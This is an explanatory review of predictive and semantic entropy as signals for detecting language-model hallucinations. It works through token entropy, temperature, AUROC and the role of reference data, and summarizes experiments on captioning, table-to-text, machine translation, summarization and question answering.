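# Entropy as a hallucination flag in language models, and its dependence on reference data

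## What is predictive entropy, and where can reference data enter a hallucination detector?

Predictive entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the outputs it could produce for a given input. It is low when nearly all the probability is on one output and high when many outputs are about equally likely. Researchers use it to look for hallucinations, which are statements that are false or unsupported by the source they should rest on. Systems such as ChatGPT write these as fluently as everything else. Researchers expect wrong answers to come disproportionately from spread-out distributions, so high entropy can serve as a warning when the right answer isn't available.

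Other detection methods look a claim up on the internet or have a second model check it. Uncertainty measures use the model's own confidence instead, which Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) count as a significant advantage in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. But testing whether the warning works, or acting on it, still requires reference data, meaning anything that brings in outside knowledge of what is right (stored answers, source texts, human labels).

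### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a token often stands for three or four characters, though very common sequences usually get their own token. At each step, the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36.

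The program can either take the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Sampling can give different answers to the same question, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how much they differ. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) gives the rule for applying temperature, which is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and then divide by the total so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 a distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

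Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 to measure entropy, and one more at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer. They graded only the low-temperature answer, so the answer they marked right or wrong was generated separately from the ten they used to compute the entropy score.

### The entropy formula

For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy is

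H = −Σ p ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The unit is the nat. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, illustrate uncertainty with a toy vocabulary of three tokens, and their figures make for easy arithmetic. Suppose the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The likely token contributes 0.98 × 0.020 = 0.020, and each unlikely one contributes 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046, which makes about 0.11 nats in all. If each token has probability one third instead, each contributes 0.366 and the total is 1.10 nats. That is ln 3, the most that three outcomes can give. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the ceiling is about 10.4 nats.

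Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy of the distribution 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from 0.90 to 0.59 nats, without any change to the model. Entropy figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same sampling settings.

The formula applies either to the next token, which gives token entropy, or to whole answers. Researchers can't list every possible answer, so they estimate the entropy over answers from a handful of samples. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups sampled answers that mean the same thing before applying the formula.

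### Why a missing fact might show up as entropy

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, so a model can learn them only if they appeared in its training data. One example is a private person's birthday. A model may have learned that the answer to "When was she born?" is a date without having had any training text that included her birthday. If its probabilities match real frequencies, it should give each day of the year a probability of about 1/365. The entropy is then about 5.9 nats, and a sampled answer will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

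A reader of that answer sees an ordinary date with no sign of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to training and evaluation procedures that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and compare the models to students facing hard exam questions. If they are right, an answer's wording is a poor guide to how much information the model had, and the probability distribution that produced the answer may be a better one.

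In a medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the target of the drug sotorasib correctly, as KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly, as KRAS G12D. They call arbitrary wrong answers like this confabulations, which they treat as a subset of hallucinations, and their method is meant to detect only these. SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers to one question, is based on the same intuition. As *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes it, factual responses should stay consistent across samples, while hallucinated ones should diverge and contradict one another.

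This is an expectation about how models behave, and it can fail in both directions. If a model splits its probability evenly between "sofa" and "couch" for a picture that shows one, the entropy is 0.69 nats, but neither answer is wrong. If it puts 0.98 on a false token, the entropy is only 0.11 nats, but the answer is almost certainly wrong. Xiao and Wang make the point formally by splitting the entropy sum into a part from tokens that suit the input and a part from tokens that would be false. For the chance of hallucination to be close to zero, the false-token part must be close to zero. But they could not derive a rule that more entropy always means more hallucination. *SAC3* (2023) reports both failures when checking sampled answers against each other. In one, the answers agreed but were false. In the other, ChatGPT's first answer was correct, but several of the answers it then gave at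 a higher temperature were not.

Entropy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and Kang and colleagues tie hallucination to this kind. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data or the question itself. For example, "Name a city in France" has many good answers, and a model that spreads its probability over them has made no mistake. Xiao and Wang's toy example shows how several separately trained copies of a model could be used to tell the two apart. Suppose three copies each put a probability of 0.98 on a different token. Their average is a flat distribution with an entropy of 1.10 nats, the same as for three copies that are each undecided. But each confident copy has an entropy of only 0.11 nats, and the remaining 0.99 nats measures their disagreement, which counts as epistemic. Entropy from a single model doesn't provide this breakdown,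 and Farquhar and colleagues do not attempt one.

### Two senses of hallucination

The word hallucination covers two different failures. A model can make a statement that its source does not support, or a statement that is false about the world. Kang and colleagues call these faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination, and so does *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). (Kang and colleagues also put ignored instructions and self-contradictory reasoning under faithfulness.)

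An answer can be true yet inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and a false answer can be consistent with them. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, illustrates this with the Olympic Games. If a model is given a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful to the source. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, "Tokyo" is false but consistent with its training data. *HalluLens* does not count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, because it reserves the word for output inconsistent with the input or the training data. It treats factuality as a separate problem which needs an authority outside the model to define the truth. Many other researchers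 use "hallucination" for both kinds of error.

The choice determines what reference data a study needs. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested on RAGTruth, a dataset where human annotators marked every passage that the supplied text contradicted or failed to support. A true statement counts as a hallucination in RAGTruth if the text does not support it, though it would count as correct if graded against real-world facts. The model's probabilities, and therefore the entropy, are the same under both grading methods.

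### Scores, flags and AUROC

A detector gives each answer a numerical score. To turn scores into yes-or-no alarms, or flags, researchers must pick a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. They mostly compare detectors on the scores alone, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Agnimo and colleagues define AUROC as the probability that an error receives a higher uncertainty score than a non-error. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues define it using confidence instead, so the right answer should get the higher score, but reversing the scale doesn't change the AUROC.

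It is easy to work out by hand for a small set. Say a detector gives two right answers scores of 0.1 and 0.5, and three wrong answers scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2. Pair every wrong answer with every right one and check whether the wrong one scored higher:

| | Right answer, 0.1 | Right answer, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 0.4 | yes | no |
| Wrong answer, 0.9 | yes | yes |
| Wrong answer, 1.2 | yes | yes |

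Five of the six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would leave it at 0.83. Flagging answers also requires a threshold, which the AUROC calculation doesn't use. With a threshold of 0.3, this detector catches all three wrong answers and raises a false alarm on one of the two right ones. With a threshold of 0.8, it raises no false alarms but misses one wrong answer.

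AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. Suppose there were 100 right answers at 0.1 and another 100 at 0.5, with the same three wrong ones. The AUROC would still be 0.83, but a threshold of 0.3 would now raise 100 false alarms to catch three errors. For this reason, Agnimo and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged.

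### Four ways in for reference data

Calculating the entropy figures above doesn't require the correct answer. A distribution of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11 nats whether the likely token is true or false. Reference data can enter a detector at four places outside this calculation, and "depends on reference data" can mean any one of them.

1. Labelling responses as right or wrong. Agnimo and colleagues needed several methods for this in a single study. For short factual questions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters compared each response with a reference answer, the answer the dataset stores as correct. For RAGTruth they relied on the human annotations. For questions about things that do not exist there was no reference answer, and the Llama model checked only whether the response rejected the false premise. A rule that compares a response with a reference answer is called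 a correctness function, and different rules can disagree about the same response.

2. Comparing detectors. Nobody can compute an AUROC without knowing which answers were wrong, so every ranking of detectors rests on labels. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty estimators across four datasets and three models. They found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, and that the ranking of the estimators shifted substantially from one setting to another.

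3. Setting the threshold. A score of 0.7 nats does not come with an instruction to raise an alarm. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual remedy in its account of SelfCheckGPT: tune the threshold on a validation set, then apply it to new responses.

4. Training the detector. Some detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples what a wrong answer looks like, often from the model's internal states. On trivia questions put to Llama 3 8B, Kang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850 for SAPLMA, a classifier of this type, against 0.799 for semantic entropy, which needs no training. On long biographies the order reversed, with 0.651 for SAPLMA and 0.682 for semantic entropy.

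It is not always clear which methods belong in the last category. Mahalanobis distance, for example, scores a response by how far its internal representation lies from those in a separate collection of examples. Agnimo and colleagues class it as training-based because it needs that collection, while Kang and colleagues list it as requiring no training. The collection provides information about what typical representations look like, not about which answers are true.

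A single experiment can use reference data in some of these ways and not in others. Farquhar and colleagues describe semantic entropy as unsupervised, and it did not use the 400 training examples they drew from each dataset. One of the methods they compared it with, a classifier on the model's final hidden state, was trained on examples with known right answers. Another received up to 20 graded examples in its prompt. To compare all the methods, the researchers had GPT-4 check each answer against the dataset's reference answer. Labels also played a small part in the design of semantic entropy. For the biography experiments, the researchers chose the model that judges whether two answers mean the same by picking the one that gave the higher AUROC on training data.

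## Are tokens chosen under high entropy more often hallucinated?

Tokens chosen under high entropy are hallucinated more often on average, at least when a model writes from a source such as a picture, a table or a document. Xiao and Wang showed this in 2021 for image captions and sentences about tables, and by the end of 2022 other researchers had reported similar patterns in translation and summarization. The link is weak for any single token, and the researchers could detect it only because they had human labels, reference texts or a fixed list of objects. In all of these studies, a hallucination is anything the source does not support, even if it is true.

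### Suitable tokens and false tokens

In Xiao and Wang's split of the vocabulary into tokens that suit the input and tokens that would be false, the chance that a sampled token is hallucinated is the total probability of the false ones. The entropy divides along the same line:

H = −Σ p ln p (over suitable tokens) − Σ p ln p (over false tokens)

The suitable-token part can be large for harmless reasons, such as a choice between "sofa" and "couch". The false-token part doesn't rise steadily with the chance of hallucination. A single false token with probability 0.01 contributes 0.046 nats. At a probability of 0.37 it contributes 0.37 nats, the maximum for one token, but at 0.98 it contributes only 0.02, less than when it was very unlikely to appear. Because the formula gives no general rule, Xiao and Wang ran experiments.

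Entropy also depends only on the probabilities at a position in the text, not on which token the model picks there. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 nats whichever one the model picks. Xiao and Wang list this among the limitations of their analysis.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

They also wanted to know whether gaps in a model's knowledge predict hallucination better than ambiguity in the data does. To separate the two, they trained several copies of the same model and averaged their predictions, a method called a deep ensemble. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged distribution. The aleatoric part, which reflects ambiguity in the data, is the average of the copies' entropies. The epistemic part, which reflects gaps in knowledge, is the remainder and measures how much the copies disagree. In the three-copy example from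 the previous section, the epistemic part is 0.99 nats when the copies confidently disagree and zero when all three are undecided.

An ensemble uses several times as much computing as a single model and involves training the copies. It doesn't require knowing which token is right.

### Hallucinated objects and verbs in captions

In their captioning study, Xiao and Wang tested four models of different designs on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with captions. They first looked at objects, using MSCOCO's closed list of object types, along with synonyms, to decide automatically whether an object in a caption was hallucinated. They then sorted the object tokens into bins by entropy. The share of hallucinated tokens in each bin rose with entropy for all four models.

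There was no such list for verbs, so they labelled those by hand. About 3,500 of the captions contained a verb such as "holding" or "eating", and for each model they judged whether the verb suited the picture in 400 of them. These are the percentages of hallucinated verbs at each level of entropy:

| Entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.99 |
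| 0.8–1.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| 1.6–2.4 | 2.27 | 3.39 | 1.92 | 6.58 |
| 2.4–3.2 | 12.86 | 6.58 | 12.77 | 8.82 |
| 3.2–4.0 | 15.71 | 12.07 | 17.24 | 12.00 |
| Above 4.0 | 31.03 | 22.03 | 25.53 | 43.75 |

The trend is clear, but the individual figures are rough. With 400 captions spread over six bins, some bins must be small, and the 43.75% error rate could come from as few as 16 verbs, seven of them wrong. Even in the highest-entropy bin, every model got most verbs right. The Transformer also made some errors in the lowest-entropy bin, which an entropy flag would miss.

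Some of Xiao and Wang's examples suggest where the uncertainty comes from. The word "motorcycle" had an entropy of 0.58 for an ordinary motorcycle in a parking lot and 4.80 for one covered in vines. "Cake" had an entropy of 0.09 at a wedding and 5.29 in a picture where candles in the background looked like cakes. The vine-covered motorcycle really was a motorcycle, so a high-entropy flag there would have been a false alarm. (They say that they cherry-picked these examples.)

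The correlations are much weaker than the binned results might suggest. Across the four models, hallucination had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.36 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.13 to 0.30 with aleatoric uncertainty. A correlation of 0.36 means that uncertainty accounts for about 13% of the variation in whether a token is hallucinated. Epistemic uncertainty had the higher correlation for every model, but the difference was tiny for the FC model (0.313 against 0.299).

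### Sentences about tables

In their second study, Xiao and Wang used ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables in which annotators highlighted certain cells and supplied a sentence describing them. They averaged token entropy over each sentence their model wrote for the 7,700 validation tables, then compared the sentences with the lowest 5%, middle 5% and highest 5% of averages.

| Average uncertainty | BLEU | Fluent | Faithful to the table |
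|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.04–0.27) | 72.8 | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Medium (0.83–0.89) | 31.5 | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| High (1.83–3.74) | 10.2 | 46.0% | 41.3% |

BLEU measures word overlap with a reference sentence, so it needs a stored answer for every table. Human judges rated fluency and faithfulness.

The contrast in faithfulness is large, partly because the comparison leaves out 85% of the sentences and keeps only the extremes. Fluency also drops sharply at high uncertainty, where more than half of the sentences weren't fluent, so high entropy may indicate bad output in general rather than hallucination in particular.

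The judges also compared the number of table facts in each sentence with the number in its reference. Sentences with medium uncertainty covered more facts than their references 16.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% at low uncertainty and 4.7% at high uncertainty. Xiao and Wang suggest that entropy is higher for facts that references include only sometimes, in which case entropy can rise when a model adds a true fact.

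### Steering the model away from uncertainty

If uncertain tokens are more often wrong, a program could avoid them while it writes. Captioning systems commonly use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial sentences, extends each of them by every possible token, and again keeps the best by log-probability. Xiao and Wang's uncertainty-aware beam search ranks them by

log p(y|x) − λ u(y|x)

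where x is the input, y is the partial sentence, u is its accumulated uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. They ran it with ensembles of five models. The results for the BUTD captioning model were:

| Penalty | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | Generic captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,328 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Epistemic, λ = 40 | 6,912 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Epistemic, λ = 80 | 6,493 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
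| Aleatoric, λ = 4 | 4,349 | 4.1% | 28.4% |

The two kinds of uncertainty differ in size, so their weights are not comparable. Reducing hallucination to about 4% with the aleatoric penalty turned more than a quarter of the captions into generic text such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". The epistemic penalty degraded the captions far less.

The penalty still removed true content along with false. If the percentages are shares of the objects mentioned, an epistemic penalty of 40 eliminated about 110 hallucinated objects and about 300 real ones. In one caption, a penalty of 20 removed a table that wasn't in the picture and correctly added that the flowers in the vase were white. In another, a penalty of 20 had no effect, and a penalty of 80 changed "lots of food" on a cutting board to "a bunch".

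On ToTTo, human judges rated 100 sentences at each setting. Faithfulness rose from 79% without a penalty to 84% at λ = 10, then fell to 80% at λ = 20. With samples this small, a five-point change could easily be due to chance. Fluency fell from 92% to 83% and then 73%, and BLEU fell from 40.1 to 33.6 and then 27.4. The heavier penalty also removed correct facts, such as the event where a sailor earned 164 points, the 2008 Summer Olympics.

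### Why nobody can list the false tokens for an open question

All of these experiments needed reference data to test whether uncertainty predicted hallucination, though not to compute the uncertainty itself. The object results were the easiest to label, because annotators can use a closed list to check whether "table" belongs in a caption. Xiao and Wang acknowledge that the set of false tokens depends on context and is hard to determine automatically, though they say one fixed set may be enough for some restricted tasks.

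This doesn't work for a question like "When was she born?", where the answer could be phrased in many ways. A model might begin with "She", "In" or "The", none of which is true or false. If the right year is 1953, the token "19" could lead to the right answer or to 1935. In the sotorasib example from the previous section, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D are identical until the last letter. Only the finished statement is true or false, and many tokens can appear in both true and false statements. Listing the false continuations at every step would also require already knowing the answer, which would make a detector unnecessary.

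### Machine translation

Translation researchers mostly used sequence log-probability, a measure closely related to token entropy. It is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, whereas entropy at a given position averages over every token the model could have written there. Both are calculated from the same next-token distributions.

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) trained a German–English model and had it translate about 1.3 million sentences it hadn't seen in training. They counted a translation as a hallucination only if it was detached from the source, so a mistranslated name did not qualify. The model translated one sentence, about moving into a room, opening the windows and breathing deeply, as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

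Such failures are rare, so they ran several detectors over all the translations and picked mainly from those with suspicious scores. Professional translators then labelled 3,415 of them. About 60% were correct, and 294 were hallucinations. Sequence log-probability was the best of the detectors that needed no reference translation. It performed on par with COMET, a trained metric that compares the output with a human translation. COMET-QE, the version that needs no human translation, found fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET.

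This is probably the strongest early evidence that a model's own probabilities can replace reference answers. But the dataset contains only translations that at least one detector had picked out, so it probably leaves out fluent hallucinations that every detector scored as normal.

The same dataset also gives a less flattering picture. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, measured an AUROC of 0.834 for sequence log-probability. It depended heavily on the type of hallucination:

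| Type | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fully detached from the source | 0.956 |
| Strongly but not fully detached | 0.802 |
| Oscillatory (repeats words or phrases) | 0.711 |

The figure on repetitive output is probably low partly because a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it appears. To catch 90% of all hallucinations, the detector also had to flag 59% of the translations that weren't hallucinations, or about 1,840 false alarms for 265 hallucinations caught. The false alarm rate should be lower on ordinary text, since many of these translations were in the dataset because a detector had scored them badly, and about a third contained lesser errors. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of the source and the translation, reached 0.917 and falsely flagged 27% when catching the same share of hallucinations.

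*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* also tested whether hallucinations persisted when the model translated the same sentences again. For each of 200 flagged translations, the researchers generated ten alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, then used COMET-QE to pick the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to a third of its earlier level. In most cases the model could produce a good translation but had not done so the first time.

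*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with another model in 18 translation directions, again using labels from professional translators. The dataset has 2,865 examples, according to *OTTAWA* (2024). For whole sentences, sequence log-probability was the most stable detector across the 18 directions, and several methods that had beaten it on German–English no longer did.

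The ranking changed for individual words. A measure of how much each source token contributed to the output beat log-probability, and combining the two worked better still. The researchers fitted that combination to labelled examples, so it is a trained detector.

In their English-to-Spanish examples, log-probability errs in both directions. The model correctly translated "Kemet." as "Kemet.", but the log-probability was −2.76, worse than for most of the hallucinations they list. They suggest that the score was low because the output was short and consisted of a rare word. In another sentence, the model expanded "the House" to "la Cámara de Representantes". The annotators marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated because the source did not contain it, but the translation had a high score of −0.39. The added words are correct in the context of American politics, so the label depends on counting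 anything the source doesn't support as a hallucination.

### Summarization

In summarization, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked at token entropy itself. They used XSUM, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For 500 of these summaries, human annotators had marked the spans that the article did not support. The researchers ran two summarization models over the text and recorded the average entropy at each kind of token:

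| | Supported tokens | First token of an unsupported span | Later tokens of the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.39 | 3.11 | 2.45 |
| The other | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.74 |

The table leaves out the models' names because the paper's text and its appendix attach them to opposite sets of figures. (The appendix also gives 3.81 where the text has 3.69. The text is probably right, since 3.81 fits as the average over all unsupported tokens, which has to lie between 3.74 and 4.20.)

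Entropy is higher at the start of an unsupported span, then drops almost to the level of supported text. After the first word of an invented name, the rest can be easy to predict. A detector based on token entropy might therefore catch the start of a hallucination but miss most of it, and averaging entropy over the whole sentence would weaken the signal.

A more serious limitation is that the labelled summaries were the dataset's reference summaries, which people had written. The entropy figures show that the models were uncertain where a writer had added information from outside the article, as anyone given only the article would be. The figures don't directly show whether a model's own hallucinations also begin where the model is uncertain.

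The researchers then used this finding to build a decoding method. When entropy is below a threshold, the program chooses tokens by log-probability as usual. Above the threshold, it subtracts from each token's log-probability a weighted term for how likely the token would be without the article, which favours words tied to the source over words that are just common. They tuned the threshold and the weight on the 500 labelled summaries, and used the same summaries to show that the method lowers the scores of hallucinated tokens.

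The evidence on newly generated summaries is mixed. One automatic measure of factuality rose for both models (from 0.155 to 0.167 and from 0.126 to 0.128), while another fell (from 0.221 to 0.193 and from 0.232 to 0.227). The researchers trust the measure that rose because its underlying model was trained on XSUM, but they did not have people judge the output. Their example is an article about a drunk driver who killed an off-duty police community support officer. The method led one model to add, correctly, that the driver had been drinking, and the other to write, incorrectly, that the crash "killed a couple". *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea by comparing each token's probability with its probability in the article's subject area, and reports more faithful summaries on XSUM.

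### Token-level signals in later work

Researchers still use token entropy, often as a baseline for other methods. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), for example, compares it with classifiers trained on a model's internal states. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested uncertainty scores on 17 language models, using a dataset with a label for each entity. Scores based on individual token probabilities tended to flag too many entities as hallucinated. Methods that took context into account did better but were still far from reliable. The excess flagging fits the older results, in which rare words and unusual pictures raised the entropy of correct output.

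Other researchers have changed how they combine token entropies. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found that the shape and tail of the distribution of token entropies carry a signal that a plain average loses. Their Calibrated Entropy Score combines the mean with the maximum. *TRE* (2026) applies token entropy to diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and reveal tokens over a series of steps. It adds up the entropies of the tokens revealed at each step instead of averaging them, on the grounds that revealing more uncertain content at once carries more risk.

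Calculating token entropy exactly requires the full next-token distribution, which many commercial models don't provide. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) describe two alternatives, sampling many outputs to estimate the distribution or running the text through a different, open model. The second option measures the other model's uncertainty, which may be a poor guide if the two models' knowledge differs. The authors still call uncertainty one of the simplest and most powerful cues, but say that entropy fails completely when a model is confidently wrong.

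Checking a detector token by token also requires a label for every token. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), these labels come from strong models such as GPT-5, so the reference data is itself language model output. These models are so expensive to run that the researchers use them only on small evaluation samples.

One response to these weaknesses is to combine token probabilities with measures of whether sampled answers agree in meaning. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that the two kinds of signal fail in different ways. A classifier trained on both gave the best results in nearly half of the model-dataset combinations. Two methods that need no training labels were also competitive, but their thresholds needed careful calibration.

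## How is entropy measured over the meaning of whole answers?

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and applies the entropy formula to the groups. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. The method doesn't require labelled examples of right and wrong answers, but it relies on a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and that model's mistakes affect the score.

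### Why longer answers have lower probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with each extra token. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.33, while a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.012 only because it is longer.

Nobody can compute the entropy over all possible answers, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 strings of ten tokens. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, dealt with both problems for translation and speech recognition. They estimated the entropy from a limited number of sequences and divided each log-probability by the sequence's length:

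H ≈ −(1/S) Σ (1/L) ln P(y)

Here S is the number of sampled sequences, y is one of them and L is its length in tokens. Dividing by L, called length normalization, gives both answers in the example above the same value, 0.22 nats per token.

Malinin and Gales also derived a version that averages the token entropies along each sampled sequence. It uses the whole next-token distribution at every position, so it may give a stable estimate from fewer samples. The formula above uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, so its estimates are noisier.

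Farquhar and colleagues say that normalizing for length amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on length. They do it because it has had some success in practice, but say it has little theoretical justification. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that longer answers sometimes really are more uncertain. In their experiments, normalization had a large effect on a dataset with both long and short reference answers, and no effect on one where nearly all were at most a few words long.

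Normalization can also hide uncertainty about a single important word. Suppose the name of a city has a probability of 0.1 and every other token has a probability of 0.99. The normalized probability (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) is 0.63 for a five-token answer and 0.88 for a twenty-token answer. The longer answer looks safer even though the city has the same probability in both.

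### Different wordings of the same answer

Suppose a model has ten ways of naming Australia's capital, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra", each with a probability of 0.1. Naive sequence entropy treats every string as a separate outcome, so it is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten outcomes, even though all ten answers mean the same thing. The entropy would be the same if the model gave ten different cities a probability of 0.1 each.

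Kuhn and colleagues give a similar example for the capital of France:

| Possible answers | Naive sequence entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the second row, semantic entropy adds the probabilities of the two Paris answers before applying the formula, giving 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London.

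Farquhar and colleagues give a real example in which LLaMA 2 70B answered a question about which construction sector includes refineries and mills. The sampled answers all named the industrial sector but worded it differently, so naive entropy wrongly predicted a confabulation, while semantic entropy did not.

### How to calculate semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues first sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1. Each token had to be among the 50 most probable and within the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. These restrictions are common in text generation, but they exclude unlikely alternatives. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.92 and "Sydney" 0.08, the program never draws "Sydney", and the measured entropy is zero.

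The second step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The model that checks entailment needs the question as input too, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. It means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers the question "What is the capital of France?"

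To save time, the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group. Ten answers take nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions.

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large for this step, a relatively small language model, in a version trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They checked its groupings against 300 generations they had labelled by hand, and its accuracy was 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

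The third step is to add up the probabilities in each group and calculate the entropy:

P(c) = Σ P(s), summed over the answers s in group c

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the groups

With length normalization, we have to rescale the group totals. Say three sampled answers have normalized probabilities of 0.8 ("Canberra"), 0.6 ("It's Canberra") and 0.6 ("Sydney"). The Canberra group adds up to 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. Dividing each group's total by the overall total of 2.0 gives 0.7 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney, so the entropy is 0.61 nats.

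Some companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues propose discrete semantic entropy, which uses the share of sampled answers in each group as its probability. If six answers say Canberra, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne, then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

In their experiments it performed about as well as the standard version.

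This calculation does not identify the right city. Six answers of Sydney, three of Canberra and one of Melbourne would also give 0.90 nats, and ten answers of Sydney would give zero. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so a threshold of 0.5 nats would flag a final answer of Canberra even though it is right.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If a model names a different city 5% of the time, a set of ten samples won't include that city about 60% of the time. If one of the ten differs, the discrete score is 0.33 nats instead of 0.

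Researchers disagree somewhat about what kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from the data or the question. Although the method is meant to detect missing knowledge, entropy from a single model doesn't separate missing knowledge from a question with many good answers. The 2024 paper also criticizes the original paper for introducing the measure without proper theoretical grounding, and proposes sampling answers that differ more in meaning.

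### The 2023 experiments and later changes

Kuhn and colleagues tested their original version on OPT, a family of language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions from memory, and CoQA, where it answers questions about a paragraph of text. They marked the answers using a word-overlap rule.

With ten samples per question, the largest model's answers fell into more groups when it was wrong:

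| Dataset | Average groups, right answers | Average groups, wrong answers | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.89 | 3.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| CoQA | 1.27 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Counting the groups of answers that share a meaning works nearly as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA, so most of the signal there comes from how many different answers the model gives, while the groups' probabilities add more on CoQA.

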